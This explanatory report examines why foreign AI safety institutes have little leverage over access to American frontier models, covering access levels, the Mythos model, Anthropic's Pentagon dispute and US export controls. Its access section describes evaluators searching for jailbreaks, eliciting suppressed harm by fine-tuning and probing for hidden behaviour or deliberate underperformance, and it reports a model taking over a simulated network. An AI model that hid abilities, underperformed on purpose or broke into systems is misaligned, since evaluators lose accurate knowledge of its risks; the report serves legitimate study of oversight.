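# Why governments outside the United States have little leverage over access to American AI models

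## What does access to a model mean, and which governments are asking for it?

Several governments run bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. These bodies are usually called safety institutes, though their official names vary. Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Canada each have one. Most of the companies whose models they want to examine are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

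The most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, come mostly from the United States and China, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an "AI middle power" as a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer (a company at the leading edge of capability) but has a market, rules or influence that affect how models are deployed. Its cut-off for a frontier developer, taken from a Californian law, is 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations spent on training one model. Outside estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below that line. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent company.

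A foreign safety institute that wants to study a leading American model before customers get it generally has to ask the developer for access. The developer can refuse, and the US government can object even when the developer is willing.

### The bodies that want to test

The table sets the five foreign bodies beside their American counterpart, the US centre.

| Body | Founded | Host | Budget or staff | Does a law oblige developers to cooperate with testing? |
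|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | About $80 million a year | No |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | More than 140 staff planned at launch | In part, through the AI Act |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | – | No |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | 2024 | A state research institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT | – | No |
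| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years, announced at launch | No |
| US centre | 2024 | Department of Commerce | $10 million a year | No |

The last column matters most for what a government can demand. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty middle-power jurisdictions provision by provision and found that only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they recorded are in binding law. Almost every evaluation body in their sample also lacks the power to act on its own findings, so an institute that found something alarming would mostly have to persuade someone else to act.

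The US centre examines unreleased models from all five of the American companies named above, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported in August 2026, but its budget does not explain that access. Its $10 million is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The British figure in the table is calculated from that ratio. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* adds that the American sum had not changed in three fiscal years. In July 2026 a bill to raise it to $20 million was still before Congress, and the bill's sponsor thought the centre needed closer to $100 million.

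The American and Canadian bodies have both used the abbreviation CAISI, which causes confusion. The Canadian one is the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a pivot away from "safety". By October 2026 the American body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In articles from before that autumn, "CAISI" nearly always refers to the American body, unless the article is about the Canadian government.

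The centre's place in government is also shifting. Two former officials told AP anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is still part of the Commerce Department.

### How deep the access goes

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary subscription to a copy of the model itself. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for testers. With black-box access, the tester enters prompts and reads the outputs. With grey-box access, the tester also sees or adjusts some of the model's internals. With white-box access, the tester can inspect everything.

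The most limited form of access is to the public product, where a tester faces the same safeguards as any customer. The model is trained to refuse certain requests, and filters screen prompts and answers. These safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. Limits on the number of queries can also keep the tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result.

An API, which lets the tester's own software send prompts to the model, removes much of the second problem if the developer allows enough queries. With the safeguards still on, the tester can run large batches of prompts and search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards. But a refusal is still hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to design the attack, or it may be able to but refuse because of its training.

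The developer can reduce the safeguards by switching off the filters or supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model that was never trained to refuse. The tester can then estimate the upper limit of a dangerous ability, and comparing the results with those from the protected version gives some idea of how much the safeguards help. In 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI access to test models without guardrails, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and internal policy guidance, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.

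Access can also include the model's reasoning and the developer's documents. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this "chain of thought" can reveal that a poor result was a disguised refusal rather than a limit of ability. Documents can show what testing can't, such as which topics the developer kept out of the training data or what its own tests found. On some points, a developer may offer assurances instead of documents. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI assured METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

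Grey-box access makes it easier to measure how often a model gives a rare answer. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, which is often enough to matter in a product with millions of users. A tester who can only sample needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once, because (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>30,000</sup> is roughly 0.05. A language model produces text in fragments called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. A tester who can read the logarithms of these probabilities (log-probabilities) can add them up along the answer to calculate its probability directly. This works only for an answer the tester can already write down, and a dangerous answer may have many wordings.

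Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data the tester chooses, is a still deeper form of access. It can bring out harmful behaviour that safety training suppressed, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on how harmful the model's behaviour could be than prompting does. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for models that customers can fine-tune themselves, since a customer could bring out the same behaviour.

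The fullest form of access is to the weights, the numbers that training produced and that make up the model. White-box testers work with the model's internal signals while it runs, and can look for hidden behaviour or deliberate underperformance that questioning would not expose. They do not necessarily need a copy of the weights, because the developer can offer the same tools through a restricted API or on its own premises. The developer can later withdraw that access, whereas an institute that held a copy could go on testing without asking again. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

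Deeper access carries more risk for the developer. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and a leaked list of weaknesses in its safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think existing technical and legal protections can handle most of these risks, and that grey-box access is "clearly within reach" today. However, they are arguing from outside the companies, which would bear the risk if they were wrong. Some evidence for deeper access also comes from a developer. CyberScoop reports that government testers found a jailbreak so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it, and that the company concluded that deeper access leads to more sophisticated discoveries.

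### When the access comes

The timing of access can matter as much as its depth. If testers get a model before release, the developer can still change it or hold it back in response to what they find. If they get it at release, they can test the final version, but customers have it too. Testing after release can still expose flaws for the developer to fix, but any harm may already have begun.

The US government's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, covered access to models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described access for US and UK government testers "at various stages of model development", which is more useful because flaws are easier to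 fix early.

Access also varies in length. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, a team can run its existing tests and catch the obvious problems, but it usually can't build new tests for a new kind of model or repeat the ones that broke. A longer testing period causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version tested differs from the one on sale.

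### Claude Mythos Preview, and two reasons for wanting a model

Much of the argument over access in 2026 concerned one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and said that it would not make it generally available because it could find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Through the Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. The programme began with about 50 organisations, most of which build or maintain critical software. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Some sceptics thought the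 alarm was overdone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* records their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. In October 2026 Anthropic said that it would move Glasswing's members to a tier of a broader access programme that also covers newer models.

A government might want access to such a model for two purposes. One is testing, which lets a public body measure the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute had this kind of access to Mythos Preview and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises and, in 3 of 10 attempts,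 completed a 32-step attack that took over a simulated company network. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-guarded target.

Defensive access lets an organisation use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. Canada's government obtained this in June through its cyber security centre, as its AI minister confirmed in Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). Defensive access is easy to confuse with access for testing the model itself, and the same article also mentions Canada's "involvement in testing Mythos". But a cyber agency that scans government software with Mythos learns about the software. It may also get an impression of the model's skill, but it has no particular reason to measure how well the safeguards hold or how much the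 model could help someone trying to build a bomb. A country can therefore use a model without being able to judge its risks, and the reverse is also possible.

### What would count as leverage

A government has leverage over a developer if it can make granting access a better choice for the company than refusing. Granting access takes staff time, may delay a release, and carries some risk of a leak. Refusing has very few consequences where no law requires cooperation. A government can try to change that with penalties or by closing its market. It can also make granting access more attractive, for example by employing testers who find flaws that the company's own staff missed.

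By this definition, access alone doesn't prove leverage. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the British body's work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary", and the companies clearly benefited from it. Britain has some leverage if they would miss the testers' findings, but little if they cooperated mainly out of goodwill, because they could then stop without losing much. The two cases look the same until a developer has a reason to refuse, such as an objection from Washington. A foreign government would then need to offer or threaten something that outweighs the displeasure of the developer's own government.

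## Why do American developers put Washington first?

A simple sum gives an idea of how much a foreign government would have to offer or threaten. When a developer decides whether to let a foreign body test a model, its net gain from saying yes is

*V* + *rM* − *c* − *qU*

*V* is the value to the company of whatever the testers find. *M* is the penalty the foreign government could impose for a refusal, and *r* is the chance that it would. *c* is the burden of cooperating, in staff time, delay and the risk of a leak. *U* is what the company loses if Washington punishes it for consenting, and *q* is the chance of that punishment. The term *rM* counts as a gain because a company that consents avoids the penalty. If the total is above zero, the company is better off granting access.

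The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, and only show how the terms interact. *V* is 5 and *c* is 2 throughout.

| Situation | Sum | Net gain from consenting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody threatens anything | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| Washington objects (*q* = 0.1, *U* = 100) | 5 − 2 − 10 | −7 |
| Washington objects, and a foreign regulator can fine (*r* = 0.2, *M* = 600) | 5 + 120 − 2 − 10 | 113 |
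| US law forbids the access (*q* near 1, *U* = 5,000), with the same foreign fine | 5 + 120 − 2 − 5,000 | about −4,877 |

Voluntary access is fragile in this model because the company gains little from granting it. A 3 per cent chance of losing $100 million cancels a gain of $3 million. American officials may not even have to threaten the company if it suspects that they would mind.

When the American objection is mild (*r* = 0.2), at the original odds a foreign fine above $35 million is enough to make the company provide access. If the company puts the chance of being fined at only one in a hundred, even a $600 million fine isn't enough, because it counts for just $6 million and the total falls to −$1 million. Once American law forbids the access, the foreign fine would have to reach about $25 billion at those original odds.

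This calculation simplifies a real decision. It leaves out aversion to risk, but a company about to sell shares to the public may avoid a small chance of a huge loss even if the average outcome is acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The calculation also includes breaking the law as a financial cost, but most companies would obey their home country's law even if the calculation favored breaking it.

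When Washington itself requests access, the *qU* term disappears, because Washington won't punish a company for agreeing. *M* is then large, because it covers whatever the US government could do to a company that refused.

### What Washington can give and take away

American developers have their headquarters, most of their senior staff and their most valuable assets within reach of American courts. A foreign government can fine a company or shut it out of a market, but it would struggle to enforce an order against engineers in San Francisco. The US government has stronger tools, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to supply what national defence requires. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the act to make Anthropic provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation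 Is Illegal*.

The tool that could push *q* close to 1 is export control, a legal restriction on giving specified technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. If Washington applied one to a model, showing that model to a foreign tester without a licence would itself be an offence. A company can gamble that annoyed officials won't act, but it has far less room to gamble that they won't enforce a clear legal ban.

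The US government is also a large customer, and it can add indirect pressure by telling its contractors which software they may use in government work. OpenAI seems to expect federal purchasing to become part of AI regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes a "procurement gate" alongside evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits. Such a gate would presumably make sales to the government depend on meeting the other requirements.

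Washington can also raise *V*. A tester may need secret information to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is accurate. The US centre is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from several agencies take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Foreign institutes can consult their own intelligence services, but American employees with American security clearances can probably discuss the details most freely with their own government.

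### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best evidence for the size of *U* comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that was unrelated to foreign testing. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and in September it insisted on being free to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

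The talks failed. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the department to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

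Anthropic sued, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from Defense Department work alone. He said the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions of dollars". The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports both estimates. Rao was trying to persuade a judge to stop the measures, so he had a strong incentive to describe a bad case. The larger estimate also depends on how many customers would interpret the ban as broadly as possible.

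However, at least one customer was worried. The design-software company Figma had built AI features for federal agencies on Claude, and in May it told investors that the dispute might harm its sales to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Customers like Figma have a reason to choose a supplier on good terms with Washington. If Rao was even roughly right, the invented loss of $5,000 million in the table is not outlandish.

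The courts have since split. The government had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation separately. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She pointed out that officials had continued to discuss working with Anthropic on Mythos, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her order doesn't require the government to buy anything from Anthropic, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* notes.

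On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Their ruling doesn't bar the company from working with the rest of the federal government.

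Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the administration had urged the full court to refuse. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, Anthropic's win in California has not freed it from the ban because, as *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes, the government only had to win once.

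The September ruling gives other developers reason for concern. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggests that a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers could now reach American companies whose restrictions interfere with government operations. It is speculative whether an official could also apply the law to a company that had let a foreign body examine a model's internals, but a cautious company lawyer might raise the possibility.

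The dispute is better evidence for *U* than for *q*. It shows that the administration will inflict a large loss on a developer that defies it over military use, but not that it would do the same over a test in London or Tokyo. A closer case, because it concerned sharing a model, came in spring 2026, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The article doesn't describe any penalty.

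The dispute also suggests that developers do not always do as Washington wishes. Anthropic kept its two restrictions even though its finance chief thought they might cost it billions. A company may accept a financial loss for something it cares about enough, so if Anthropic cared as much about foreign testing, an American objection might not be decisive. But the restrictions covered uses of its model that Anthropic considered dangerous, and testing by a particular foreign government would be a much less obvious reason to defy Washington again.

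### From two testing agreements to five

The US government obtained its access to unreleased models by agreement, starting with the memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that it announced on 29 August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

Under that first arrangement, the American institute planned to give the two companies feedback on safety "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The two governments had agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. Washington therefore openly supported developers showing models to British testers that year, so *q* was close to zero.

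The Trump administration kept the testing but changed its purpose. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025, he presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That July, Trump's AI Action Plan put the renamed centre in charge of assessing models for national security risks.

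On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. It said it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The Commerce Department has also made the centre the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI, so a company can reach experts from many agencies through one office.

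The May announcement does not mention Britain or any other foreign partner. It lists the state of international AI competition among the subjects the agreements should help the government understand. A press release can leave out ongoing cooperation, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. NIST's two announcements summarise the agreements without giving their text, so it is unclear whether the new terms limit what a developer may show to foreign governments.

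These agreements are voluntary, but Tom's Hardware notes that the announcement came one day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The companies had probably been negotiating for longer than a day, but a developer that expects compulsory testing has a good reason to volunteer while it can still influence the terms.

Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with one department while it was suing another. The dispute also affected the centre. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had given up his shares in the company to become the centre's director, lost the job after four days. The Washington Post had reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. The company still kept giving the centre its models, perhaps because its dispute with one part of the government made it more important to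 have allies in another.

### The White House Accord

By autumn the administration wanted commitments that went beyond testing. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary framework. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

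- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

None of the four layers is a government test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method, so it supplements the centre's agreements but does not replace them. Their members also differ. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five developers in the May arrangement.

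The companies have since agreed to deadlines. Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December, according to the Singaporean news outlet CNA, which lists SpaceX where earlier accounts listed xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

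No law requires companies to meet any of these dates, so the Accord is legally no more binding than a request from a foreign safety institute. But the Accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, and Washington could pass that law. A developer that ignored a deadline would also embarrass a president who had signed the document. Canada or Japan could request the same four layers, but they would have much less leverage over a company that missed the deadline.

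### Reasons other than fear

Developers have ordinary reasons to prefer one government tester, and some would apply even if Washington had no preference. Security is probably the most serious. An unreleased model is among a company's most valuable secrets, and each additional tester could leak details about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each tester has an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak. If all six government bodies that might ask (the American one and its five foreign counterparts) tested the model, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 6 per cent.

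Engineers' time is another constraint. Someone at the company has to set up the testers' access, raise their query limits, prepare a version of the model without safeguards and work out why a test failed. The few people who can do this are likely to be busy in the weeks before a release, when the testers want them.

A second institute may also mostly repeat the first one's findings, in which case its *V* might be 1 instead of 5, while *c* is still 2. Without a threat from anyone, the sum is then −1. A company that thinks this way will accept one or two good testers and turn down the rest. It will nearly always keep the American institute, which can offer classified expertise and is the most dangerous to refuse.

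The companies' public remarks fit this preference, though they don't settle the motive. When OpenAI signed its 2024 agreement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level". Jackson interprets this as a dig at a California bill. On that reading, he was objecting to American states rather than foreign governments, but he still wanted a single authority. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told Jackson that he hoped the work would offer a framework "that the rest of the world can build on". In that picture, other countries adopt an American system and don't necessarily run parallel tests of their own.

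There is also good evidence on the other side. British testers examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, two months before Anthropic signed anything with the American institute. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said publicly that the American work would build on the British test, and he called it "amazing" that governments had set up such institutes. Clark may have said this for publicity, but that motive less easily explains why OpenAI gave the British institute models without guardrails in 2025, or why Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards after government testers broke them. Both companies seem to have found the foreign testers useful when Washington approved of the work.

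A foreign institute can address most of the ordinary objections by building secure facilities, asking for less of the engineers' time, or developing tests that nobody else runs. Each of these lowers *c* or raises *V*. But the institute has very little influence over *q*, which depends on how American officials feel about the access.

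## How can the US government stop a foreign body from testing a model?

The US government can keep a foreign institute away from an American model by ordering the developer to get a licence first, arranging to see the model before anyone else does, or asking the developer to hold back. Only the order has the force of law. The Trump administration tried all three in June 2026. Its measures covered almost everyone abroad, including foreign testers, though they were not the target.

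### How export law can reach a model

The Commerce Department decides which American goods, software and know-how need a licence to go abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Export Administration Regulations. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, American-origin items remain subject to these rules wherever they are. If a British institute held a copy of an American model's weights, the US government could therefore require a licence before the institute passed the copy to Paris.

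The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include both sending items out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a "deemed export", because the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Letting someone read a specification or explaining it in conversation can count as a release, according to SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from an American national laboratory. A Japanese tester who flew to San Francisco to work in a developer's office could therefore need the same permission as one who stayed in Tokyo.

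The Commerce Department normally publishes a list of the items it controls, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that particular exports now need a licence. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A company that receives one can apply for a licence or go to court, but it must stop the exports in the meantime. If it ignores the letter, it risks criminal and civil penalties.

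### Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave a limited group Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

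Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever located. Bloomberg obtained the letter and quoted its main sentence in a report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics.

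Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, including its American customers, because it couldn't reliably identify foreign nationals. Much of a model's traffic doesn't come from people logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that prompts also come from customers' internal tools and from autonomous agents, any of which may be working for a foreign employee. An internet address can suggest a user's location but not their nationality. The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

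The sentence Bloomberg quoted makes no exception for allied governments. UK AISI had examined Fable 5 weeks earlier, but under that wording Anthropic would have needed a licence to let UK AISI examine the model again.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions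 Remain*. A Canadian engineer at a listed American firm could therefore use Mythos 5, while a tester at the Canadian AI Safety Institute in Ottawa could not. Fable 5 stayed offline because the letter did not change its restrictions, according to Fortune (2026).

Lutnick removed the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after he had imposed them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to the letter of 26 June, and to look for security risks proactively, according to DW. The wording about releases is loose, but it could give officials a say in who gets a later model, and when.

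### Is using a hosted model an export?

The weights are the easiest part of a model for the Commerce Department to control. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, considers them the clearest fit for its controls because they are the technology itself. But when someone in London uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the user receives only the model's answers.

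BIS used to say that this kind of use was not an export. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote use of cloud software fell outside the rules as long as no technology or source code changed hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House would have had little reason to pass it if Commerce already had the power to control such use.

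Commerce could reply that a user can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a user sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. The rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Distillation is a similarly indirect way to recover what is inside a model, so the essay argues that there is little reason for the law to treat it more strictly.

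Another theory is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers output such as working attack software. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, and most of their output has nothing to do with hacking. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

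Lutnick's two legal grounds also fit the letter poorly. One is a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and Japanese. The other is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technology. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

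The table applies these arguments to the kinds of access a foreign institute might want. The ratings are inferences from the legal commentary, not court rulings.

| What the foreign tester gets | How well export law fits |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Well, because the technology itself leaves the country |
| The weights or design documents, seen in the developer's American office | Well, as a deemed export, if Commerce controls that technology |
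| Answers that contain working attack software | Arguably, if the answer itself is controlled technology |
| Log-probabilities or fine-tuning through an API | Unclear, because the tester learns more about the model but never holds it |
| Ordinary answers through an API | Poorly, given the three BIS opinions |

The US government therefore has the strongest legal case for blocking the deepest access. It can also control an unreleased model more easily than a public one, because the rules exempt published software. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed that exemption for its models. A developer could hardly claim it for a model that only a few testers had seen.

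No court had settled these questions when the controls ended. Legion, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Lutnick cancelled it a week later, so there was little left for the judge to block.

The procedure was also in dispute. Four members of the House asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered part of the question at a hearing in July, saying that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

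Even a legally doubtful order can stop testing for as long as the US government needs it to. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive but obeyed it within hours. A company that ignored such an order to challenge its legality would risk being prosecuted before a judge ruled the order unlawful, and few would take that risk so that a foreign institute could run its tests.

### The first look at a new model

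Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that gives the US government a chance to see some models first. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence service, decides which models have hacking abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". The threshold comes from a classified set of tests. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could:

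- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive the model
- work with officials to choose those partners

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order does not bind developers, and it expressly rules out using this framework to create a compulsory licence for new models. It also doesn't mention foreign governments, so it doesn't forbid a developer from giving UK AISI access to a covered model. But a company that takes part gives the US government up to 30 days of exclusive access to the model, and the two then choose together who gets access next.

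The US government's head start could leave a foreign institute too little time to test a model, even if nobody in Washington objects to the testing. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model six weeks after finishing it. If the US government uses its full 30 days, only 12 days remain before the launch. A foreign tester that needs the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice could not finish unless the developer postponed the release. The developer might let both governments test at the same time, but then the US government would not get the head start that the order describes.

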